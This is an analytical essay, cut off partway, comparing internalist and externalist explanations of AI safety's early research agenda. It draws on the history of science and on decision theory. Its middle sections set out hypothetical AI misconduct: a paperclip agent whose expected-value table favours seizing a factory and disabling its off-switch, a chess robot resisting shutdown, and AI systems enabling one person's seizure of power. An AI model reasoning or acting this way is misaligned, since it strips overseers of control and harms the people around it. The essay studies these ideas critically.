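# Internalist and externalist explanations of AI safety's research agenda

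## What it means to explain why a research field chose its problems

AI safety is the study of how to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The field took shape in the early 2000s around the fear that somebody would build a very capable AI system that pursued the wrong goals. Its early members wrote much less about the danger that a few people would use such systems to take power over everyone else.

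AI safety's choice of problems has two competing explanations. The formal-lineage explanation traces the agenda to rational-agent theory, which models a decision-maker as choosing whatever has the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes). Anyone who pictures an AI system this way will soon ask what it values and what happens if it values the wrong thing. The founders'-position explanation traces the agenda to the founders' class, gender, networks, occupations and funders.

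Historians of science have argued over this kind of question since the 1930s, mostly about seventeenth-century physics, and their terms apply here. Internalism is the view that a science's own ideas, problems and evidence mainly explain its development. Externalism is the view that social, economic or cultural conditions explain a large part of it. The formal-lineage explanation is internalist, and the founders'-position explanation is externalist.

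### The two dangers

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Suppose a shipping company trains a system to cut delivery times and rewards it according to a figure on a dashboard. The system learns to improve the figure by recording parcels as delivered before they arrive. A much more capable system with the same goal might rent extra servers to protect its record and lock out engineers who try to correct it, because a corrected system would score worse.

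In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarise the general argument behind such stories. The argument is that as AI systems become more capable, they will gain agency, roughly the ability to take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. Their goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, because a system with almost any goal has reason to accumulate resources. Writers who argue this way point to small present-day cases in which designers rewarded the wrong thing or a system learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

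Power concentration is the danger that a few people or organisations use AI to gain lasting control over others. Suppose a head of government hands policing, tax collection and the command of armed drones to AI systems that obey him alone. Unlike earlier rulers, he does not need officers and clerks, some of whom might refuse an order. He cancels the next election. The systems do exactly what he asks, so research that made them more obedient to him would make matters worse.

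The field's definitions show how it weighted the two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues with setting the early technical agenda, and that paper defined the subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. The ruler's drones are harmful, but they do nothing unintended and may be well designed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that people in the field often treat research on the private concentration of power and resources as marginal to AI safety or outside it. They cite such research from 2018 onwards, and interest in it within AI safety has grown recently. So the question is why the people who called their work AI safety largely left the subject to others.

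### Koyré's Scientific Revolution and Hessen's Newton

Alexandre Koyré, a Russian émigré historian, gave the internalist view its most famous form. He argued that Copernicus, Galileo, Kepler and Newton produced modern science by adopting a new metaphysics, a set of deep assumptions about what the world is like, rather than by discovering a method of observing facts and generalising from them. Like Plato's followers and unlike Aristotle's, they took nature to be fundamentally mathematical, and the new physics and astronomy could develop from that assumption. The historian John Schuster, who describes Koyré's account in *Old and Outdated Tales of the History of Science I*, a chapter of his textbook, adds that Koyré did not want to explain the change of metaphysics itself by political, economic or religious causes. Koyré's account does not explain why several astronomers changed their minds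 in that period and not two centuries earlier.

The Soviet physicist Boris Hessen defended the opposite view using the hardest case he could find, Newton's *Principia*. In *The Social and Economic Roots of Newton's Principia*, a paper he gave to an international congress of historians in 1931, he argued that Newton's treatise on mechanics grew out of the needs of early capitalism. Merchants and the states that backed them had to build ships, aim cannon and pump water out of mines, which are all problems of mechanics. Hessen argued, roughly, that the *Principia* in effect answered these problems by providing the general theory of mechanics. He also devoted a section to Newton's philosophical outlook and the class struggle of the English Revolution.

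Schuster replies in *Old and Outdated Tales of the History of Science II* that the *Principia* contains nothing about pumping mines or shooting cannon. Newton set out laws of motion and applied them chiefly to the planets. Hessen confused the book's later uses in engineering with what its seventeenth-century readers found in it. J. D. Bernal, a British scientist and fellow Marxist, saw the difficulty and proposed that capitalism gave rise to the scientific method, which delivered its technological benefits only from the late eighteenth century. Very little could count against a theory that allows so long a delay. Schuster does not think these objections refute externalism, since economic change may well have affected the direction of seventeenth-century science even if Hessen was wrong about the *Principia*.

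Someone who derives AI safety's research agenda from rational-agent theory still has to explain why the field's founders adopted that theory and applied it to machines. If the explanation is instead that the agenda served the founders' interests, it has to rest on evidence of those interests in what the founders wrote and did, not merely on the fact that the agenda suited people like them.

### Why historians came to distrust the division

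By the end of the 1980s most historians had stopped sorting causes into internal and external. Shapin (1992), in *Discipline and Bounding*, explained what had gone wrong, and Dalziel (2005), in *Science and Society*, gives a full account of Shapin's reasoning.

One complaint is that the terms of the debate favoured the internalists. Dalziel imagines a biologist who keeps careful laboratory records, belongs to a political party and volunteers at a soup kitchen. If "internal" means the laboratory and "external" means everything else, internal factors must come first, because the biology is done in the laboratory. A historian can write a purely internal history of biology, but a purely external one would leave out the biology itself.

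Shapin also objected that there is society inside science. Schuster's example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century Danish astronomer, illustrates this. Brahe wrote first of all for the 20 to 50 professional astronomers in Europe who could accept or reject his claims. Some had strong patrons and others had none, and some had access to instruments that others lacked. Astronomy happened within this community, and the community was thoroughly social. Shapin's remaining objection was that the people historians study drew the line between what is inside and outside science in a different place. A natural philosopher who believed his experiments glorified God would not have thought of religion as outside his work.

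The term "external" was also ambiguous. Martini (2011), in *La relación Merton-Shapin a partir del debate historiográfico internismo/externismo*, notes that writers used it for politics, economics, culture, ideas from other fields, or all of these at once. The Cold War added to the confusion, since many externalists were Marxists and many internalists wrote partly to resist them. But Martini stresses Shapin's warning that historians who dropped the terms "internal" and "external" had neither solved the underlying problem nor shown it to be a false one.

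Dalziel thinks Shapin swung too far towards sociology. He points out that historians of science are the ones who study Newton because Newton's greatest contributions were to mathematics and natural philosophy. An account of the social arrangements that left out his work on the planets would miss what Newton was doing.

AI safety has awkward cases of the kind Shapin had in mind. Suppose a donor reads rational-agent theory, estimates the expected utility of various grants and pays for research on misalignment. The money looks like an external cause, but the donor's reason for giving it looks internal. Although the grant can't be sorted into either category, one can still ask whether the donor would have paid for the same research without the theory, and whether a donor from a different background with the same theory would have done so. These questions still make sense now that the old division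 has collapsed. In *Internal History versus External History*, the philosopher Nanay defends a related view, that historical explanation needs both kinds of history, though he regards external history as more basic.

### Choosing a problem and believing an answer

Problem choice means which questions researchers decide to work on, as distinct from which answers they accept. The two can have different causes. Flooded mines might explain why a natural philosopher studied water pressure, but not why he concluded that it increases with depth, since he would have found the same thing where no mines had flooded.

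The American sociologist Robert K. Merton built this distinction into *Science, Technology and Society in Seventeenth-Century England* (1938), which started much of the debate. Most readers know the book for its argument that Puritan values encouraged the rise of English science. The second half deals with economic and military influences on what scientists studied, and Merton complained that about nine in ten discussions ignored it. In *The Other Merton Thesis* (1989), Zuckerman tried to draw attention back to this half and called its subject "the problem of problem choice".

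*The Three Merton Theses* (Enebakk, 2007) describes how Merton studied scientists' choice of problems. He went through 6,034 biographies in the *Dictionary of National Biography* to see how far the English elite had turned towards science. He then analysed about 2,000 articles that the Royal Society published in its *Philosophical Transactions* between 1665 and 1702, to track how interest moved between sciences and between problems within a science. Finally, he asked what drove these shifts, and in particular whether scientists chose their problems for wholly personal reasons or social forces guided the choice.

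Merton answered cautiously. Shapin (1988), in *Understanding the Merton Thesis*, shows that he never offered a social cause for the content of scientific knowledge or for scientific method. Merton wrote that specific discoveries "belong to the internal history of science", and he thought the same was mainly true of small, short-lived changes of interest. He reserved social explanation for large shifts, such as the growing attention to hydrostatics or the direction of much English science towards military and economic ends. Schuster (2020), in *Robert Merton's Sociology of Science*, likewise calls him an externalist who avoided the technical contents of science. Many internalists could accept this position, because they allow social causes for what scientists choose to study but not for what they conclude. The sociologists who began the strong programme at Edinburgh in the 1970s rejected this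 division and sought social explanations of beliefs as well, whether true or false.

The puzzle about AI safety is mainly about problem choice. A researcher may think misalignment and power concentration are equally dangerous, yet work on misalignment because her mathematical training suits it or because someone will pay her to. Neither her training nor her funding is evidence about whether misaligned systems are likely.

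When the problem is a danger that nobody has yet seen in full, though, choosing it is harder to separate from believing in it than it was in hydrostatics. Anyone could study water pressure, whatever they expected to find, but people who devote a career to preventing a future catastrophe usually do so because they already think it fairly probable. Explaining why they chose the problem therefore requires explaining, at least in part, why they believed in it, so the compromise that suited Merton works less well here. It works better for comparative questions. Skills, friends and funding may explain why someone worked on misalignment *rather than* power concentration, even if they firmly believed in both dangers.

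### Beginning, spreading and lasting

"Why did AI safety concentrate on misalignment?" combines three questions that may have different answers: why a few people began with that agenda, why others adopted it, and why it lasted as the field grew.

Martini reports that older internalists could accept that social conditions affected how scientific knowledge spread, but flatly denied that a dominant group of scientists might have formulated it in response to political circumstances. One could similarly argue that AI safety's founders reasoned their way to misalignment from rational-agent theory, and that money and friendship then helped the idea spread to universities and companies. It is also possible that a chance circle of acquaintances started the agenda and that researchers elsewhere adopted it because they found the arguments good.

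In a 1936 essay, Merton used evidence from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Germany to argue that the Protestant ethic still shaped people's interest in science long after many of them had given up the theology behind it. If he was right, an effect can outlast its cause, and whatever sustains the effect then needs its own explanation. Thomas Kuhn proposed one general mechanism in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Scientists who share a paradigm, a set of model achievements with the theories and techniques that go with them, learn from it which problems are worth solving and how to solve them. Newcomers who train on the standard problems later set those problems for the next intake. A research agenda passed on this way can outlast both its founders' circumstances and the arguments that first recommended it.

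The three questions call for different evidence. To explain how work on a problem began, one needs dated documents from a handful of people, since an argument that someone wrote down only after choosing the problem cannot have caused the choice. To explain how it spread, one needs to know who joined, whom they knew and what they had read by then. To explain why it lasted, one looks at what researchers did after the money, the membership or the machines had changed. Evidence for one question is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Merton's best-known figure is that 42 of 68 members of the Royal Society in 1663 were Puritans, far more than their share of the population. This is evidence about who took up science, but not about why one of them picked hydrostatics. A count of the backgrounds of AI safety's founders would have the same limitation.

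### Where the field ends

All this assumes that we can tell who was in the field, and what there is to explain depends on the answer. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a field that hardly resembles the one described so far. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic literature, up to 1 November 2023, for work that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added more papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, then sorted the results into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail when their data are corrupted or unusual. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", comes about as close to the founders' agenda as any of the categories, and includes a well-known paper on corrigibility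 (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) in agents that maximise utility.

If the field is defined this way, it was never mostly about misalignment, and little remains to explain. But that result depends heavily on how the review selected papers. The word "robust" brings in many papers on classifying noisy data, whose writers may never have thought of themselves as part of a safety movement. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two online forums where much of the early discussion took place, and that they covered preprints only in part. Their review also provides little evidence about power concentration, because they excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe algorithms, and a study of monopoly or state surveillance would seldom meet that criterion. Their figures are good evidence that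 engineers did a great deal of safety work outside the founders' circle, but weak evidence about what the circle itself neglected.

On what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes research on bias, privacy and the concentration of power, along with research on misalignment. They argue that many people in the field would accept this definition if asked, but in practice apply a narrower one, in which the field is about catastrophes caused by future systems. However, they are recommending how to use the term from now on, which cannot show how people used it in 2005 or 2015. Their argument does show that the definition people adopt affects what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts, so a narrow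 agenda can reproduce itself.

Both explanations are about the narrower community, which grew up around the founders, their forums and the organisations that hired and funded their successors. One has to identify this community by its people and institutions. If membership meant being worried about misalignment, it would be true by definition that members had that worry, whatever the community's history.

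### Two causes that arrived together

Confounding remains a problem even after we have specified the community and separated the questions. Confounding means that two possible causes occur together, so we cannot tell their effects apart. Suppose every pupil in a school who takes advanced mathematics comes from a rich family, and most of these pupils go on to study physics. The mathematics, the money, or both may have led them to physics, and studying the same pupils further will not show which. We would need to find poor pupils who took the mathematics and rich pupils who did not.

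The founders of AI safety are in the position of those pupils. They knew rational-agent theory, but they also had a particular social background and particular friends and backers. Merton faced the same problem. As Shapin recalls, after his chapters on military and economic needs Merton conceded that scientists might have divided their interests in much the same way without those pressures, because many of the problems also arose from the development of science itself. He claimed only that outside factors had played some part, and it was hard to claim more from one country and one period.

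The obvious way to separate the influence of theory from that of social position is to find people who knew the theory but had a different background, or who shared the background but did not know the theory, and see what they worried about. Dates also help, since a cause has to come before its effect. But theory and position may also have influenced each other. The founders' schooling and friends may have led them to rational-agent theory, which may then have led them to worry about misalignment. If someone reached the theory by another route and arrived at the same worry, that would show that the theory was enough to produce it. The founders' position could still explain why they, rather than other people, held the theory when the field began.

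## The internalist case: the agenda follows from rational-agent theory

The formal-lineage explanation is that AI safety's founders took a theory of rational choice from economics and statistics, applied it to machines, and found that a machine that fitted the theory would be dangerous unless it had exactly the right goals. If so, the field worked on misalignment mainly because of an argument developed across a handful of texts published between 1944 and 2014, and the writers' lives matter much less.

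### From axioms to rational machines

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency behaves as if maximising expected utility. Their proof assumed objective probabilities, like the odds on a roulette wheel. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage generalised the result to subjective probabilities, which represent a person's own degrees of belief and change as evidence comes in (Naudé 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*).

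The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives a modern version with four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, so that it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the odds of A are good enough, and will keep B when they are bad enough.
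- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, provided the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing either way.

An agent that satisfies all four will act as if it always chose the act *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, and Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in it, or how strongly the agent believes that *s* is the actual state. U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. The Σ means we add up the products for every possible state.

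Economists used this theory as an idealised picture of people, who often break the axioms in experiments, but AI researchers could use it as a design. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook since 1995, presents the whole field as building rational agents. Naudé cites the 2021 edition, which defines AI as the study of agents that perceive their surroundings and act on what they perceive. He also quotes the computer scientists Parkes and Wellman, who say AI researchers aim to build a "synthetic homo economicus". Students who learn the subject this way learn to think of a program as something with an objective.

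### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's two theses

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, considered where such objectives might lead in a paper he presented at the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. People usually cite a later version, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). By "drives" he meant tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

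Omohundro (2009), a transcript of his talk on that paper published in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and whatever the system is made of. If such a system can alter its own software, it will want to, since a better algorithm improves all its later performance. When it examines itself, it will look for preferences that waste resources. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy driving in circles. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that some competitor is exploiting. A system redesigning itself would try to remove all of them, if doing so took few resources, and by the expected-utility theorem it would end up behaving as a rational economic agent.

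Omohundro then asked how such an agent would behave if its only goal were to play chess. It would guard its utility function, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, and it would try to get more computers, energy and matter.

Nick Bostrom put the argument in its most general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent machine would be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked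 the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but they file them because not doing so would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

### An illustration with paperclips

A simple example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic behind these claims. An agent runs a factory, and its utility is the number of paperclips it makes this year. If it keeps to the plan its owners permit, it will certainly make 1,000,000. It could also start by trying to seize a second factory from the firm next door, which it thinks has a 70 per cent chance of working. If the attempt succeeds, it will make 2,000,000. If the attempt fails, the police will halt production early, and it will make only 200,000.

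Next, suppose the agent keeps to the permitted plan but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its owners will switch it off before it has made anything. It could certainly disable the switch, but doing so would take about a week and reduce its output by 20,000 paperclips.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the permitted plan | 1 × 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Seize the second factory | 0.7 × 2,000,000 + 0.3 × 200,000 | 1,460,000 |
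| Leave the off-switch alone | 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 | 900,000 |
| Disable the off-switch | 1 × 980,000 | 980,000 |

The agent seizes the factory and disables the switch. Seizing the factory is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 44 per cent, and disabling the switch is worthwhile if the chance of being switched off is above 2 per cent.

The agent needs no malice to make these choices. Its utility function does not include its neighbours or owners, so it has no more reason to hurt them than to spare them. It is not afraid of dying either. If the owners offered to replace it with a machine that would certainly make 1,500,000 paperclips, more than it expects to make even by seizing the factory, it would let them switch it off. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, makes the same point about his chess robot, which might kill a roboticist who kept trying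 to unplug it because nothing in its utility function gives murder a negative weight.

The owners could try to fix the utility function by subtracting 600,000 for seizing a factory. The permitted plan would then score higher, 1,000,000 to 860,000. But the penalty would not cover bribing the neighbour's staff or draining the town's electricity supply. The owners would have to think of every such plan in advance, or find a way to write down everything they care about.

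### The research agenda that came out of the formula

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a technical research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes.

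Most of their open problems correspond to parts of the expected-utility formula. An agent needs a model of a world that contains the agent itself in order to have credences. It also needs a way to be uncertain about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, since the standard theory assumes that it already knows them all. It needs an account of what would happen if it performed an act that it will not perform, so that it can assign that act a utility. Somebody has to supply the utility function, U, which has to include whatever people value. An agent that maximises U also has a reason to stop its programmers from changing U, unless they find a design that removes that reason.

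This correspondence is the best evidence for the formal-lineage explanation. Many sorts of people might worry about powerful machines, but it's hard to see why anyone would list uncertainty about mathematics as a safety problem unless they had started from this theory. The machines of the time did not require this choice of theory, either. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on MIRI's website, sets aside the reinforcement learners of its day, which seek only to maximise a reward signal, in favour of a future AI with a utility function over states of affairs.

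The formula may also explain why power concentration received less attention. It contains one agent and one utility function, so someone looking for gaps in it would not come across the question of how people should share control over the agent. However, the correspondence is evidence about only one organisation's list of problems in 2014. Engineers elsewhere who worked on safety drew up their lists differently, and the agenda was published more than a decade after the founders began to worry.

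### What a rational reconstruction can show

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used the term "rational reconstruction" for a history that presents a field's development as a series of good inferences. In the method he set out in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), the historian starts with a theory of good scientific reasoning, tells the story as it would have gone if scientists had reasoned that way, and compares the result with the documents. Internal history covers whatever the reasoning accounts for, and psychology and social circumstances have to explain the rest. Lakatos gave internal history priority because he thought we can't tell what needs an external explanation until we know how far good reasons would have taken people.

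Lakatos allowed historians a surprising amount of freedom. Niels Bohr probably did not think of electron spin when he proposed his model of the atom in 1913, but Lakatos thought that a historian of Bohr's research programme could include it, since it fitted the programme naturally. The historian could use the footnotes to report what really happened. Thomas Kuhn replied that this was "philosophy fabricating examples", not history.

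Documents support parts of the internalist reconstruction of AI safety. Omohundro says that he relies on von Neumann's theorem, and Bostrom calls Omohundro's two papers pioneering. But Bostrom had already written in 2003 about an AI that makes paperclips, and some founders describe changing their minds for reasons of their own, so people may not have become worried in the order that the texts' logic suggests. The reconstruction shows only that good reasoning could have produced the agenda.

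Lakatos's method does suggest a way to test the explanation, though, by looking for external causes where internal reasons don't account for the agenda. If a research agenda on misalignment follows strictly from rational-agent theory, the influence of the founders' friends and funders explains little.

### The same sums with a person in the agent's place

Suppose the agent in the example is the head of a company instead of a machine, and her utility is her profit in dollars. Her staff are AI systems that do exactly what she asks. If she obeys the law, she will make $1,000,000. If she takes over a rival by theft and intimidation, she has a 70 per cent chance of making $2,000,000, and otherwise she will make $200,000. Her expected profit from the takeover is $1,460,000. The board of directors is her off-switch, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will dismiss her before she makes anything.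 Packing the board with her friends would cost $20,000 and raise her expected profit by more than that.

If she relied on human staff instead of AI systems, some would refuse or call the police, and the takeover might have only a 30 per cent chance of success. Its expected value would then be $740,000, and she would obey the law. Replacing the staff with obedient AI systems raises the chance of success past 44 per cent, the point above which the takeover has a higher expected value than obeying the law. This is a small case of power concentration without misalignment, since every system does what its user intends.

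People who worked with the theory were used to such substitutions. *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, by the political theorist Amadae (2018), quotes a history by Paul Erickson and colleagues, who found that Cold War researchers applied the term "rational actors" to business firms, chess players, the mafia, computers, parents and children, and nuclear superpowers. Amadae argues that the theory in principle draws no line between human and artificial agents. The formula therefore gives no reason to fear one kind of agent's ambition more than another's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book would not have steered readers away from human conflict either, since most of it is about games between several players, including how they form coalitions against each other.

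Bostrom's argument could have gone another way. He lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. One is to assume that its designers succeed in giving it the goals they choose, and to ask who will build it and what goals they will want it to have. Pursued further, that question leads to power concentration. Bostrom spends the rest of the paper on convergent instrumental reasons instead, because they let us predict something about an agent even when we know almost nothing about its final goals. That is a good intellectual reason for the choice, but it reflects a preference for general results that the axioms do not imply.

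A defender of the formal-lineage explanation can answer that few people resemble the paperclip agent, because most care about several things at once, get tired and die. This is true, but the people who lead companies and states are not a random sample, and obedient machines would free them from some ordinary human limits.

Omohundro offers another answer when he compares his chess robot to a human sociopath. Laws and police usually stop such people from doing harm, but nothing comparable exists for machines. One could add that historians, lawyers and political scientists had studied ambitious rulers for centuries, so it made sense for a small new field to take the problem that nobody else was working on. I find this the most convincing internalist reply.

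However, it rests on what other scholars were doing, not on decision theory. It also assumes that the laws would keep working after obedient machines had replaced the officials who enforce them.

A superintelligent machine could do far more damage than any human being, but that does not settle the matter, because a person who commands such a machine can use its abilities. Bostrom's argument is also strongest for what he calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals. He concedes that among agents of similar power the reasons to acquire resources are more complicated, and that nobody fully understands them. So his argument works best when somebody or something already holds nearly all the power.

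### Do the axioms imply dangerous goal-seeking?

The example of the company head shows that the theory applies to more than machines. Some critics also deny that the theory shows machines are dangerous. Bales breaks the argument into three claims: that an agent who violates any of the axioms will accept a series of trades that guarantees it a loss, that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way, and that we can make useful predictions about an AI if we know it behaves as an expected-utility maximiser. He rejects all three, though he thinks weaker versions may hold.

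Omohundro's driver example shows how violating transitivity leads to a sure loss. Nobody has found a similar argument for continuity. An agent that refuses any risk of a particular catastrophe, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk and also a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be odd, but each penny buys a lower risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Bales suggests that we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, or drop it and accept a less informative model.

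The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued against completeness in a 2023 essay, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Rome to the same holiday with a worse hotel, but can't rank either against a new piano. It might swap the better holiday for the piano, then the piano for the worse holiday, and end up worse off than it started. Thornley answers that the agent can refuse any option it likes less than one it has already given up, which avoids the loss without ranking the piano. Bales replies that Thornley's question is whether an AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility, while his own is only whether we can model its behaviour that way. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose.

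Even when a violation exposes an agent to losses, avoiding it may not be worth the effort. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can leave a board preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if each director's preferences are consistent. Competition has not eliminated such boards. Fraudsters usually make money by lying to their victims, not by exploiting cycles in their preferences, and consistency doesn't protect against lies. Checking every choice for consistency also takes more computation than any real system can do. Bostrom had already accepted part of this in 2012, when he wrote that agents who do not expect to meet clever bookmakers lose little by having some incoherent beliefs.

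Defenders of the argument can make the weaker claim that competition and training push AI systems towards consistency, particularly in situations they encounter often or in which people might exploit them. Bales finds this plausible. But this tendency would be worrying only if consistent agents were dangerous, and the axioms alone do not imply that they are.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we cannot predict that an AI will seize factories without knowing something about its goals. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back seems to have circular preferences. Yet we can say that she values a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three. Similarly, a robot that sits in a corner for ever maximises the time it spends there.

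Bales mentions that an AI will probably seek resources and try to survive if its goals extend over long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy, like winning as many chess games as possible. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could have this effect. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. He adds the condition that no other action has higher expected utility and that the extra checks have no relevant downside for the agent. This is a strong condition, because running the machine costs money.

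Whether AI systems will have far-reaching goals depends on how people build and train them, not on the axioms. Naudé, who accepts expected utility as the right theory for AI, concluded in 2023 that it confined the systems of the day to narrow "small worlds" in which worries about alignment are somewhat less urgent. He accepts the same mathematics as Bostrom but disagrees with him about the machines.

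### What might have filled the gaps

The founders needed at least two further assumptions to get from the axioms to the agenda. They had to assume that the agent to worry about was the machine and not its owner, and that the machine's goals would be far-reaching. The first assumption may have come from textbooks. In an economics course the agent is a consumer or a firm, and in Cold War strategy it was often a superpower, but in an AI course it is the program. Someone who learned the theory as a computer scientist would naturally put the machine in the agent's place. It is unclear whether to call this an internal or an external cause, because a discipline's habits are partly ideas and partly the result of who trained whom.

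Rational-agent theory has its own social history. Foka-Kavalieraki (2025), in *A Tale of Two Rationalities*, distinguishes the axiomatic tradition of Princeton and the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on military strategy, from the Chicago school's more empirical study of choices in markets. American military agencies paid for much of the axiomatic work, and she argues that each tradition's funding affected its research agenda and methods. The funding does not make the theorems less true, and the Pentagon's reasons for paying mathematicians in 1950 can't have been Omohundro's reasons for reading their work. At most, the military money helps explain why this account of rationality was available to him.

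The assumption about goals is harder to trace. Omohundro derived dangerous behaviour from the pressure on a system to become consistent. Bostrom assumed much less, since by intelligence he meant only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The conclusion stayed almost the same without one of its main premises. The published texts fit both the internalist account, that Bostrom improved the argument by removing a premise it did not need, as mathematicians often do, and the externalist account, that people who already held the conclusion were looking for the best way to defend it.

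The off-switch argument may not have needed rational-agent theory. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces it to the observation that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to keep itself running, because it can't play chess when it is off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows this easily and explains it to his friends, while adults at some of his lectures screamed at him. These are one man's recollections, and he does not say how much decision theory the angry listeners knew. But if a child can reach the conclusion without the axioms, and intelligent adults can hear the argument and reject it, we need to know what else the people who accepted it had in common.

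## The externalist case: the agenda reflects who founded and funded the field

The people who first accepted the argument had much in common besides decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who taught himself instead of going to university, was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in 2000. Bostrom took up the subject as a doctoral student in philosophy and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, at 32. In the 1990s both had been active on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. Discussion later moved to blogs and LessWrong.

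Much of the early money came from people who had made their fortunes in computing. Brian and Sabine Atkins, who were internet entrepreneurs, funded Yudkowsky's institute at the start. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, and from 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped fund its Singularity Summit, where Omohundro presented his paper. James Martin, who had grown rich writing and consulting about computers, funded the Oxford school that housed Bostrom's institute.

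A researcher who joined the field in the later 2010s listed eleven founders, people who shaped its institutions before about 2015, but warned that the list relied on gossip and fuzzy intuition. Ten of the eleven are men. Besides Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the list includes an economist, a psychiatrist, a former hedge-fund employee and a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. None was a professor of computer science.

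Rational-agent theory does not settle whether to fear the machine or its owner, or how far the machine's goals would reach. In its strongest form, the founders'-position explanation is that the founders settled both questions as people in their position easily would, and that trade unionists or refugees from a dictatorship would have settled them differently using the same theory. The founders could have been sincere and reasoned well even if this explanation is correct. Whether a social origin would discredit their worry is a separate question.

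Critics have suggested at least five ways in which the founders' position could have had this effect, and they often run them together. The five lead us to expect different things:

| Mechanism | Claim | What we should find if it was at work |
|---|---|---|
| Threat perception | People fear what could hurt people like themselves | People rank dangers according to their own exposure to them |
| Projection | Technology capitalists imagine an AI that behaves like their firms | The worry starts among people who run such firms, and the imagined machine has traits that the theory does not supply |
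| Ideology | An earlier belief about humanity's future led the founders to the worry | The founders held the belief first, and people who held it elsewhere came to the same worry |
| Recruitment and networks | People take up the worry from friends, forums and employers | Recruits knew members before the arguments convinced them |
| Funding | Donors pay for some problems and not for others | Work on a problem grows after the grants arrive |

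### Fearing what could hurt people like oneself

Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft Research, argued in her 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that warnings by Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. Those warnings, she wrote, had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She observed that the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men", and that for them the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". On this view, people whom the police, employers and banks treat well have less to fear from existing AI, so they worry about more distant threats.

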